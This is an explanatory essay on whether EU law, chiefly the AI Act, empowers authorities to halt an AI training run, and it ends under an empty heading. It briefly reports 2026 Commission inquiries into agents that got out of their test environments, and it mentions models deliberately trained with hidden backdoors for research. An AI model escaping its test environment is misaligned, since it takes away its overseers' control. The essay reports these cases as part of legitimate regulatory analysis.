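# Who could lawfully stop an AI training run in the European Union

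## What it takes to stop a training run under EU law

A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The European Union has had a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, since 2024, but its duties apply mainly to models that reach the market, which happens after training. An official who wants to stop a run must find the power either in the AI Act or in laws written for data protection, export control or national security. A halt order is a binding decision by a public authority that forbids a developer to start or continue a training run.

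### Who may act, and in what form

Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may act only within the competences that the member states have given it in the treaties, and all others remain with the member states. The Court of Justice enforces this limit, known as the principle of conferral. In 2000 it annulled a directive against tobacco advertising because the treaty article it was based on allowed the Union to improve the internal market, not to regulate it generally. The AI Act is based mainly on that article's successor, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A Commission official therefore cannot halt a training run without a legal power to do so, even if the run looks dangerous and the need is urgent.

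National governments keep all the powers they have not given to the EU, and Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each of them alone. However, they still need a national statute that authorizes them to act.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights also binds both EU and national authorities when they act under Union law. An order to halt training interferes with the freedom to conduct a business and probably with the right to property. Article 52 of the Charter allows such interference only if a law provides for it and it is proportionate to its aim, so a developer would win a challenge to an order that no law authorises.

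The legal effect of an EU act depends on its form as well as on who issued it. A regulation, such as the AI Act, binds everyone in every member state directly, without needing national legislation. A decision binds its addressees, who may be a single company, and a halt order from Brussels would take this form. Guidelines do not bind companies. The European Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), but it accepts that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines are therefore good evidence of how the Commission will act, but weak evidence of what the law allows it to do. Recitals, the numbered explanations that precede a regulation's articles, help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own.

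The Commission proposes legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, adopt it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the Parliament's research service, describes a hybrid system in which national authorities police most AI systems, while the Commission alone supervises the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so the Office has no separate legal personality and cannot sign an order in its own name. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a worrying model but cannot order anything. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries out of 27 (Marcelin, 2026). The Court of Justice can annul a Commission decision, and national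 courts review national orders.

### A law about products

The AI Act is a product law, like the EU laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. Its opening article, reproduced in EdLaw's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, lists the functioning of the internal market as the Act's first purpose, followed by the uptake of trustworthy AI and protection against harm. Product laws leave manufacturers fairly free while they develop a product. They start to apply when it goes on sale, and authorities can then inspect it, restrict it or have it recalled.

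The Act's definitions apply the same logic to AI. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, defines placing on the market as first making a system or model available on the Union market. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A provider is anyone who develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name. Putting into service means supplying an AI system for first use in the Union, including use by the provider itself.

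Under that wording, only an AI *system* can be put into service, not a model, which is a component of the system. The developer of a model alone therefore becomes its provider only by placing it on the market, though the Commission counts some uses inside a company (internal deployment) as placing it on the market.

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different systems. The definition excludes models in research or development before they reach the market, though the limits of this exclusion are debatable. Because "wide range" is hard to measure, the European Commission uses the rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic arithmetic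 step, and the total used in training is called the training compute.

The stricter rules begin at a compute threshold a hundred times higher. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to match the capabilities of the most advanced models, and is therefore classified as having systemic risk. The term covers risks of large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

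The threshold is old by the standards of the field. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The Commission could raise the threshold by delegated act, a supplementary rule that needs no new regulation, but the text in force since 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

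### A run in numbers

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, in a data centre in one member state and runs them for 90 days. Each has a theoretical peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to the 989 trillion that the European Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100. No cluster runs at its peak, because chips wait for data and for each other, so suppose this one averages 40% of it.

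The Commission's guidelines contain a formula for this: multiply the number of chips by the duration in seconds, the peak performance and the utilisation.

- Speed: 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second.
- Total: 8 × 10^18 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Time to reach 10^25: 10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1,250,000 seconds, or about 14.5 days.

The run passes the 10^23 rule of thumb after about three and a half hours, then adds roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP a day. At 50% utilisation, the figure in the European Commission's worked examples, it would reach 10^25 on the twelfth day. It could cross earlier still, because the Commission also counts later fine-tuning and the computing that a developer uses to generate its own non-public training data. Estimates may be off by 30% either way, but even the low end, about 4.4 × 10^25, is more than four times the threshold.

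The example run is large for December 2026 but well short of the largest. It uses three times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4 and about a seventh as much as xAI's Grok-3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, put GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP in the group's data, and Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The example run matters legally because its compute is six times the Act's threshold.

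Three different developers could be behind it:

- Developer A has nothing on the EU market and says that the model is for internal research.
- Developer B already sells models in the EU and plans to sell this one.
- Developer C trains solely for a defence ministry.

Different law applies in each of the three cases, even if the chips, the electricity bill and the resulting weights are identical. B is the kind of developer that product law is designed to cover. C quickly raises questions of national security, where the Union has the least authority. A is harder to place. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that anything kept in-house is out of scope, although a law about sales seems not to cover a model that never goes on sale.

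### Four things that "stopping" can mean

"Stopping" a model can mean any of four acts, and the power to do one does not give an authority the power to do the others.

The authority can forbid the run to start. This is the cleanest intervention, since no model exists yet and the developer has spent little on computing. It is also the hardest to justify, because the authority has only a forecast based on the planned compute and data, and perhaps on the behaviour of an earlier model. The authority must also know about the run before it starts.

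An interim measure (a provisional order) can suspend a run under way. This is technically easy because developers regularly save the model's state in files called checkpoints and can resume from the last one with little loss. Being able to resume also helps legally, because a provisional order should be one that a court can undo. But the checkpoints are themselves models. If the order comes on day 60, the developer already has weights trained with about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold, and an order that only suspends training leaves the developer free to use them.

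Deleting the weights deals with that problem but creates others. Deletion cannot be reversed, so it fits badly with any provisional procedure, and a court would want strong evidence before ordering it. Weights are also files that can be copied, so an authority that orders their deletion must make sure no copy remains on another server, possibly outside the Union.

The fourth act is to keep the finished model off the market. Product law does this routinely, and the Commission has express powers to do it here. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the article contains no mention of training. A market ban may be nearly as effective as a halt against developer B, which trains in order to sell, but it achieves almost nothing against A. If the feared harm arises during training or inside the company,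 for instance because someone steals the weights or the model gets out of its test environment, a market ban would not prevent it at B either.

### What a usable halt order needs

A usable order to stop a training run needs a legal basis, a responsible authority, an addressee within that authority's reach, a procedure fast enough for the run, and an effective sanction. The principle of conferral and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights require the legal basis, which must cover the specific act ordered. A power to restrict sales, for example, does not authorise an order to switch off a computing cluster. The responsible authority can be hard to identify because powers and expertise may sit in different bodies. A data protection authority may have strong powers but no mandate over dangerous capabilities, while the AI Office has the expertise but may lack the power to stop a run.

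Choosing whom to address an order to is a practical problem, because the developer, the owner of the data centre and the parent company that decides on the run may be three firms in three countries. A company from outside the Union must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market, so the Commission has someone to contact in B's case. A has no such duty, as long as it really has placed nothing on the market. The data centre is within physical reach of a member state's authorities, but an order addressed to the developer does not automatically bind the data centre's owner.

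Many legal procedures would be too slow to stop the run, which lasts 90 days and completes a little over 1% of its total compute each day. New legislation would take too long. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act this year, in November 2025, and Parliament and Council adopted it on 29 May 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). That was quick by EU standards but took twice as long as the run. Even an existing power is of little use if preparing the file, holding the hearing and reaching a decision take four months. The authority cannot simply skip the hearing, because the Charter gives a company the right to state its case before an adverse decision, although urgent procedures can shorten or postpone the hearing.

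To stop a training run, a sanction has to outweigh the value of finishing it. At an assumed rental price of 2 euros per accelerator-hour, the example run costs about 960,000 euros a day and 86 million in all. A developer that expects to earn far more than that from the model could treat a modest fine as one more cost of training. A fine set as a share of turnover deters a large seller like B but has little effect on a laboratory with no revenue. Daily penalties work better against a run still in progress. Physical enforcement, including cutting the power, belongs to national authorities because the Commission has no police.

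### Where the runs are

All of this assumes that the run takes place on EU territory, and most frontier computing is elsewhere. *Compute Forecast*, part of the 2026 scenario project Europe 2031, puts Europe's share of global AI compute at roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025. In its default scenario, the share rises to 8% in 2028 and then falls back. *Should everyone get an AI industry?*, a Silicon Continent newsletter article that draws on Epoch AI's data, gives a figure of 4.8%. It adds that the capacity is scattered, with France the only European country due to host one of the world's twenty largest data centres, a site planned for 1.1 million H100 chips.

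These shares cover all of Europe, not just the EU, and capacity is only a rough guide to where developers train. Of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI had identified by about mid-2025, two came from a company based in the EU, Mistral of France, and the larger used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This also suggests that frontier training in the EU is probably rare, but the EU could easily host the example run, whose 20,000 chips would fill less than 2% of the planned French site.

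The Union has much less power over a training run abroad. Under international law, a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, a rule that the Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case in 1927. The Union can, however, attach consequences at home to conduct elsewhere. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* confirms that the model rules apply to providers wherever they are established, once they place a model on the Union market. If developer B trained in Texas, the Commission could still threaten its European sales, and that might be enough to make B stop. The Commission would have no such leverage over developer A if A trained in Texas and had nothing to sell in Europe.

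## Checking whether the AI Act covers the run

On its plain wording, the AI Act does not cover a training run while the developer only trains the model. Coverage becomes uncertain once the developer uses an unfinished version inside the company, as some large laboratories do. A lawyer would start with Article 2(1), which lists those to whom the Act applies, and only then turn to the exclusions, because a developer that falls under no exclusion still owes nothing under the Act unless Article 2(1) covers it. Developer C, which trains solely for a defence ministry, can be ruled out early because Article 2(3) excludes military purposes, which leaves A and B as the hard cases.

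### What brings a developer under the Act

Article 2(1)(a) covers providers, wherever they are established, that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the Union market or put AI systems into service there. Point (b) covers deployers in the Union, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

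None of this describes training, because the Act applies when someone supplies or uses AI, not when they develop it. Points (b) and (c) also require an AI system, and under the AI Act's *Recital 97* a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. On day 40 the example run has produced only a set of weights on a cluster, which is not a system.

Under point (a), as in the definitions, putting into service is a trigger for systems but not for general-purpose models. Much of the dispute about internal use comes from this difference.

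### Development before release

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" from the Act until the developer places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(1) does not cover training alone, so the exclusion mostly confirms that such training is outside the Act. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, likewise describes the exclusion as consistent with the Act's scope and not really an exception to it. His commentary grew out of a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and is the most detailed treatment of the question.

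The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not depend on the developer's motive, so an official cannot defeat it by showing that B's run is commercial. The AI Act's *Recital 25* expressly extends the exclusion to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity", which means B may train a model that it intends to sell.

Excluded research must still comply with other Union law, so a data protection authority, for example, keeps its powers over a run that the AI Act does not cover. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment.

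Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) point out in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* that the Act does not define the term "real-world conditions" itself. They imagine a diagnostic system in a hospital room that sends conversations and patient data back to the laboratory but shows the doctors nothing. They argue that this may already be real-world testing if the system's intended purpose is diagnosis, but may still be development if the developer is only checking the hardware or the data connection. A training run could raise a similar problem if the developer let a half-trained agent deal with real customers to collect data. The Commission's 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents got out of their test environments, raise the related question of how far research exclusions protect tests that go wrong.

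Even so, an official would gain little by proving that the run involved real-world testing. The Act's detailed conditions for such tests concern high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or medical devices, and don't apply to training a general-purpose model.

### Why the legislators excluded research

Recital 25 bases the exclusion on the need to support innovation, respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research and development. Freedom of science is a right under Article 13 of the Charter. The exclusion also protects companies that develop products, because supporting innovation is a matter of economic policy.

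The Commission did not review the Act's effect on academic research when it drafted its 2021 proposal, and scholars criticised early drafts for lacking a research exemption, according to Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*. The legislators added the exclusions during the negotiations, but Wernick and Meding think they still paid too little attention to how AI researchers work, particularly their habit of publishing models alongside papers. In its Digital Omnibus proposal in late 2025, the Commission acknowledged that researchers needed guidelines on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), though it had mainly medical AI in mind.

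Some readers interpret the exclusions broadly. Wernick and Meding quote the legal scholar Mantelero, who says the Act is "largely not applicable to research activities", and a similar statement from a Commission web page. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a guide for software developers, lists research before release among the areas where the Act does not apply. The logic of product law supports this view.

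Wernick and Meding reply that the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and that a system that keeps adapting after deployment may never be finished in the ordinary sense. This is a good argument for applying the Act to research results that people can download and use, but a much weaker one for applying it to training, when nobody outside the company has received anything yet.

### Science as the sole purpose

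Article 2(6) contains a separate exclusion for systems and models that have scientific research and development as their "sole purpose", both when the developer builds them and when it puts them into service. Meszaros and colleagues call this the scientific-use exemption and Article 2(8) the development-phase exemption. The development-phase exemption covers unfinished work of any kind and ends when the developer starts to use or supply the result. A finished tool can still qualify for the scientific-use exemption while people are using it, provided it serves only science.

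Articles 2(6) and 2(8) are separate exemptions, and confusing them can mislead both officials and developers. An official might ask B to prove that its purpose is purely scientific, which only Article 2(6) requires, and wrongly conclude that the Act covers the run when B cannot. A developer might claim that an in-house coding assistant is still exempt as "research" long after the staff began to rely on it. By then Article 2(8) no longer applies, and Article 2(6) would help only if the company had built the assistant solely for science.

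The exemption's sole-purpose condition is strict. Meszaros and colleagues think the exemption does not apply if a university buys a commercial cancer-screening system and uses it only for research, because the manufacturer built the system for another purpose. They find it unclear whether the exemption applies if developers set out to build a clinical tool, then changed their minds and used it only for research. Pistillo finds the phrase "AI systems or AI models" ambiguous. If a company builds a purely scientific system around a general-purpose model, the "or" leaves open whether the system, the model or both are exempt.

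Recital 109 looks more generous than Article 2(6) because it refers to persons who "develop or use" models for scientific research, whereas the article requires the developer to have both developed the model and put it into service for that purpose. A company might therefore argue that using an ordinary model for research is enough. Pistillo rejects this argument because a recital cannot override the article it introduces, and cites Court of Justice judgments in support.

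According to the University of Tübingen, Michèle Finck, who holds its chair for law and AI, finds both exclusions ambiguous and hard to apply, and doubts that they give researchers the safe space legislators intended. She wants clearer guidance rather than the removal of the exclusions. Kostov (2026) notes that this complaint is unusual, since scholars normally criticise research exemptions for being too narrow. Here even a complete exclusion can look insufficient, because it protects only research with a purely scientific purpose.

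### Borrowing a test from chemicals law

The AI Act does not define scientific research, and EU law has no common definition. Pistillo therefore turns to REACH, the 2006 regulation on chemicals, which also distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research and exempts scientific research from some of its obligations.

Under REACH, scientific research means experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means scientific development connected with a product or the further development of a substance. Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency gives the example of scaling up or improving a production process in a pilot plant or in full production.

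Pistillo draws two criteria from this, scale and purpose. Scientific AI research would take place at laboratory scale under controlled conditions, and would not aim to improve capabilities, products or the training process. One of his examples is the "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden backdoor, in order to study it. Another is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations. OpenAI, for instance, trained models with an architecture similar to the long-outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero, which made the computations easier to separate. By contrast, developing a new way to use chips more efficiently would be product-oriented research.

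He doubts how far the comparison applies, because plenty of pure science is also done on an enormous scale. The paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson at CERN had around 3,000 authors. The recitals of the EU's data protection regulation interpret scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, and do not refer to scale. But if scale is irrelevant, only purpose is left, and purpose is hard to determine in AI. A laboratory may discover a new learning method out of curiosity and build its next commercial model on it a year later.

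Another weakness of the comparison is that the AI Act lacks REACH's explicit definitions and a limit that an inspector can check by weighing. Courts don't have to adopt a tonnage rule from chemicals law or create an equivalent in FLOP. The REACH criteria are useful for sorting clear cases, but an official should not base an order on them.

Developer A would do badly on both criteria, because its run is far beyond laboratory scale and a general-purpose model of that size looks like an attempt to increase capabilities, whatever A calls it. But this matters only when A begins to use the trained model. During training, A can rely on Article 2(8), which does not require the work to be scientific.

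### An exclusion inside a definition

Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of general-purpose AI models those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *AI Act for the Working Programmer* remarks that the drafters repeated the exclusion from Article 2(8) here "for some reason". The repetition matters because it takes the model itself out of the regulated category, whereas Article 2(8) takes an activity out of the Act. On day 60 the example model is well past the systemic-risk threshold, but on a literal reading it is not yet a general-purpose AI model, so it cannot be one with systemic risk.

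Wernick and Meding go further and suggest that general-purpose models have their own set of exclusions, in Article 3(63) and recitals 97 and 109. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) mention only "AI models", and they think it uncertain whether these articles extend to general-purpose ones. The ordinary meaning of "AI models" surely includes them. Still, the point at which each exclusion ends is different:

| Provision | What it excludes | When the exclusion ends | Is a commercial aim allowed? |
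|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development of a system or model | The developer places it on the market or puts it into service | Yes |
| Article 2(6) | A system or model built and used only for scientific research | Someone uses it for another purpose, or arguably when the developer publishes it | No |
| Article 3(63) | A general-purpose model in research, development or prototyping | The developer places it on the market, or uses it for something else | Yes |

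### Three readings of the cut-off

Lawyers can draw the line between excluded development and regulated use in three places. On the broadest view of the exclusions, the Act covers nothing before market placement. The text supports this view for a bare model in training, because Article 2(1)(a) requires market placement and recital 97 says the obligations for general-purpose models apply once the provider has placed them on the market. But the view is too broad for AI in general, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) also ends when the developer puts a system into service, which can happen without any customer. Even the Commission's web page, as Wernick and Meding quote it, limits the exclusion to the time before AI is "marketed or put into operation".

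A narrower view would exclude only some phases of development from the Act. Pistillo divides development into experimentation and planning, pre-training, and post-training, in which the developer refines the base model. He leaves open whether Article 2(8) covers all of these phases or only some. If it covered only experimentation and planning, the Act could apply from the start of the run. But the article refers to "any" development activity, and few activities seem to fit that description better than computing the weights. The legislators also wrote an express exception for real-world testing and could have written one for pre-training. The best support for the narrower view is the Commission's position that a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run. However, Commission guidelines cannot narrow an exclusion in a regulation, and this is the weakest of the three readings.

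The third view is that internal deployment is enough for the Act to apply. Pistillo finds four arguments for this in Article 2(1), some stronger than others.

The simplest route is that a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the Union. The definition explicitly includes own use, and the Commission's Blue Guide, its general handbook on product rules, also covers products made for in-house use. Pistillo's second route would treat internal use of a system as placing it on the market. He relies on the Blue Guide, which describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context, and on the EU's deforestation regulation, which includes use in the trader's own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

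He admits that this stretches the natural meaning of the words. It would also leave little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", although the legislators used both terms. Meszaros and colleagues understand "placing on the market" in its ordinary sense of offering a system to someone else.

The other two routes are Article 2(1)(b) and (c). A company becomes a deployer if its employees in the Union work with an internal system. A company outside the Union may fall under the Act if staff in the Union use the results its internal system produces. If A trained in Texas, ran a research agent there and sent the agent's findings to its engineers in Paris, A could come within the Act without selling anything in Europe. This argument applies only to the agent as a system in use, not to the training run in Texas.

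All four routes begin with AI systems, while the rules on the most powerful AI apply to models. Pistillo relies on recital 97 to connect the two. Under that recital, when a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Without this link, he argues, the Act would apply to weaker internal systems but not to the general-purpose models that can do the most damage.

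Recital 97 also exempts a company from the model obligations when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. On balance, this supports Pistillo's argument, since the legislators would hardly have exempted some internal uses if the obligations covered none of them. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk, because of their potential harm, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", so the exemption seems to apply only to models without systemic risk.

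However, all of this is in a recital. Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself constitute one. It would therefore be a mistake for an official to cite recital 97 as if it were an article, or for a developer to rely on recital 109 against Article 2(6).

Recital 109 conflicts with the wording of an article, whereas recital 97 may only explain what it means to supply a model "for use on the Union market". A court could accept that explanation, or it could hold that Article 2(1)(a) lists "putting into service" for systems but not for models, and that a recital cannot add it.

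Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the original memorandum, calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. It also points out that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, mentions internal use expressly, so a legislature can evidently name internal use in the text if it wants to regulate it.

Pistillo's argument is about the use of models inside companies, so it does not extend to the training run, however a court rules on it. He concedes that research and development before deployment does not in itself trigger the Act, and he places it outside the Act's scope in his diagram. Anyone who cites him for a power over training as such misreads him.

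### How a checkpoint could change the answer

Suppose that on day 30 developer A copies the latest checkpoint, fine-tunes it a little, adds an interface, and gives it to its engineers in the Union as a coding assistant, while the main run continues. By then training has used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount estimated for GPT-4.

Companies do use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. Pistillo reports that Anthropic deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training for what it calls "provisional internal use and evaluation" in its documentation.

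That phrase covers two activities that the Act treats separately. If a few engineers test the assistant for faults, A is still testing, and Article 2(8) applies. Once the staff rely on it for their daily work, A has supplied an AI system for its own use and has probably put it into service. The system then falls under Article 2(1)(a), whatever happens to the model.

A would next argue that the model is still in "research, development or prototyping", because the assistant writes code for A's research. Article 3(63) does not settle whether this means only research *on* the model or also research *with* it. Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as protecting only the work of developing a model, not the use of that model to produce other research. The wording of Article 3(63) is more favourable to A, because it refers to models "used for" research. The two kinds of research can also overlap in practice.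 Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which is built on the company's Gemini models, has helped to improve the training of those models.

If A loses that argument, recital 97 suggests that A has placed the checkpoint on the market. A would point to the exception for purely internal processes, and it has a fair case, since it sells nothing. Its case would be weaker if it also used the assistant to sort job applications, because that affects people's rights. Even if the exception otherwise applied, the checkpoint may still be covered because it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the recital keeps models with systemic risk within the rules.

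None of this yet brings the main run, which has 60 days left, under the Act. Article 2(8) excludes development of a model from the Act until the developer places *that model* on the market. If the checkpoint and the final weights are different models, A has released one and is still developing the other, so the run remains excluded. If they are one model at two stages, the exclusion ended on day 30, and the rest of the training concerns a model that the Act already covers. The text of the Act does not settle whether they are one model or two. The Commission's view of the life cycle favours treating them as one, but an official who wants to apply the Act to A's run would have to win this argument as well as the one over recital 97.

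Developer B starts from the same position as A. It is a provider of the models it already sells, but that does not make it a provider of a new model still in training, and its plan to sell the new model changes nothing before release. The Act is more likely to cover B than A if B uses a checkpoint internally, because the exception for purely internal processes no longer fits if the assistant becomes necessary for running B's paid services. If the run continued the training of a model already on sale, B would also find it harder to claim that development came before market placement, because it would have to show that the result was a new model.

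A could also bring itself under the Act by publishing its model, as an academic laboratory might. Wernick and Meding argue that uploading a model to a public repository, even for free, can count as making it available on the market. The upload would have to be part of a commercial activity, which Wernick and Meding, citing Finck, call difficult to assess when universities and companies work together. A company that had spent tens of millions of euros on a model would struggle to show that the upload was non-commercial. If A published its day-30 checkpoint alongside a paper, an official could argue that A had placed the model on the market without having to prove anything about internal use.

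## Duties that bind a developer while training is under way

Some of the AI Act's duties begin before release, at least for a developer that plans to enter the EU market. Developer B would not need permission to train at any point, but it would have to notify the Commission of the example run at about the time it starts, then assess and reduce the model's risks during training. If B has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it has also promised to continue development only if it judges the risks acceptable.

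### Notifying the Commission

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission when a model has the capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk class. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure* gives the provider two weeks from when the condition "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". The European Commission's *Article 52*, which follows the text in force since July 2026, gives the same deadline.

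The duty to notify arises once it "becomes known" that a model will pass the threshold. A provider can know this before training ends because, as Recital 112 explains, training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission therefore wants providers to estimate the total compute "before starting this run" and to notify within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. A provider with a lower estimate should track its compute use and notify once it can foresee passing the threshold.

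The recital mentions only knowledge "before the training is completed", so a developer could dispute the exact day on which it knew, but it could not plausibly claim to have rented 20,000 accelerators for 90 days without knowing roughly how much computing they would do.

The notification can be short. Under the guidelines, it should include in particular the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to calculate it. B would report 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP and show the multiplication that produced that figure.

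B may add arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. In late 2026 this has some chance of succeeding, because the legal test is whether the model matches "the most advanced models", and the Commission accepts that this level rises over time. B could point out that Grok-3 used seven times as much compute almost two years ago. However, B has the burden of proof, the Commission will consider how far the run exceeds the threshold, and planned safeguards are not grounds for exemption. B's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.

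### When the two weeks begin for B and A

The example run crosses 10^25 FLOP after about 14.5 days, but B's two weeks to notify begin earlier, when it settles the plan. If B settles the plan 30 days before training starts, notification is due 16 days before the start. Even if B waits until the day training starts to make its estimate, it must notify by day 14, about half a day before the run reaches the threshold.

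The date also affects when the AI Office sees a company's safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risks. A company that has signed the code must confirm its framework within four weeks of notification and give the AI Office access to it within another five business days. The table counts days from the start of the run and assumes that B uses all the time it has.

| When B's two weeks begin | Notification due | Framework confirmed | AI Office has the framework |
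|---|---|---|---|
| Day −30, when B settles the plan | Day −16 | Day 12 | About day 19 |
| Day 0, if B makes its estimate only then | Day 14 | Day 42 | About day 49 |
| Day 14.5, if B wrongly waits for the threshold | Day 28.5 | Day 56.5 | About day 63 |

In the middle row, B has finished more than half of the training before the AI Office is sure to have the framework. But B probably has a framework on file for the models it already sells, and would only need to update it.

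The two-week notification period may never begin for developer A, because A does not plan to place the model on the market. If A decides on day 50 to sell the model, the Act does not make clear when notification is due, since the run crossed the threshold weeks before. The most sensible deadline is day 64, two weeks after that decision. The period could begin earlier if A gives its staff the day-30 checkpoint and that use counts as placing the model on the market.

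### Risk assessment from the first day

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the guidelines that the risks to assess include those from a model's development, as well as from its release or use.

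When these duties begin depends on when the model's lifecycle begins. Under Recitals 114 and 115, providers should act along the entire lifecycle, but neither recital defines its start. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers the lifecycle "to begin at the start of the large pre-training run", which a footnote describes as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it and fine-tuning may follow. Everything the provider later does to the model belongs to the same lifecycle, and stages of development "are not considered to constitute different models".

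The guidelines then apply this to Article 55, so the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risk "continuously for each model throughout its entire lifecycle", with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. For B, that means from day 0. This interpretation is reasonable because a thief can steal a checkpoint as easily as a finished model, and the example run has produced a checkpoint above the threshold by day 15. But the lifecycle comes from recitals and its starting point from guidelines, neither of which can create a duty. If B challenged a decision about its conduct on day 5, the Commission would have to convince the Court of Justice that Article 55 itself applies that early.

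### The promise to proceed only if risks are acceptable

Article 55 does not specify how a provider should assess and mitigate risk. Independent experts supplied the detail in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk, and the chapter's first recital expressly includes development before a model reaches the market.

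While training continues, a signatory runs relatively light tests, such as automated evaluations, at trigger points of its own choosing, which it may define by time, training compute or stage of development. B might test a checkpoint after every 10^25 FLOP, which would give six tests about two weeks apart. If the results are worrying, B must look more closely or carry out the full procedure: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, mitigate them and start again. Otherwise the full procedure is due only before the model goes on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the full procedure as a process for major deployment decisions, but says it goes far beyond current industry practice.

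Measure 4.2 is the commitment closest to a halt order. Signatories "will only proceed with the development", the marketing or the use of a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, they must take appropriate measures "prior to proceeding".

On its face, this is a promise to stop. A company that finds on day 40 that its model's risks are unacceptable cannot simply carry on until day 90. But the measures that follow are less drastic: keeping the model off the market or restricting it, adding safety or security mitigations, and repeating the assessment. The list doesn't mention pausing the computation, though it is not exhaustive. Some mitigations, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests, require more training, so the promise can't sensibly forbid all work on the weights. The best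 reading is probably that B must suspend the part of training that increases the risk until it has brought the risk down. B could reply that better safeguards around the cluster are enough to let the run continue.

The promise also has limited legal force. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the code, and may count implemented commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. But Measure 4.2 is a voluntary commitment, so if a company breaks it, the Commission would still have to show an infringement of Article 55.

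### Who decides what is acceptable

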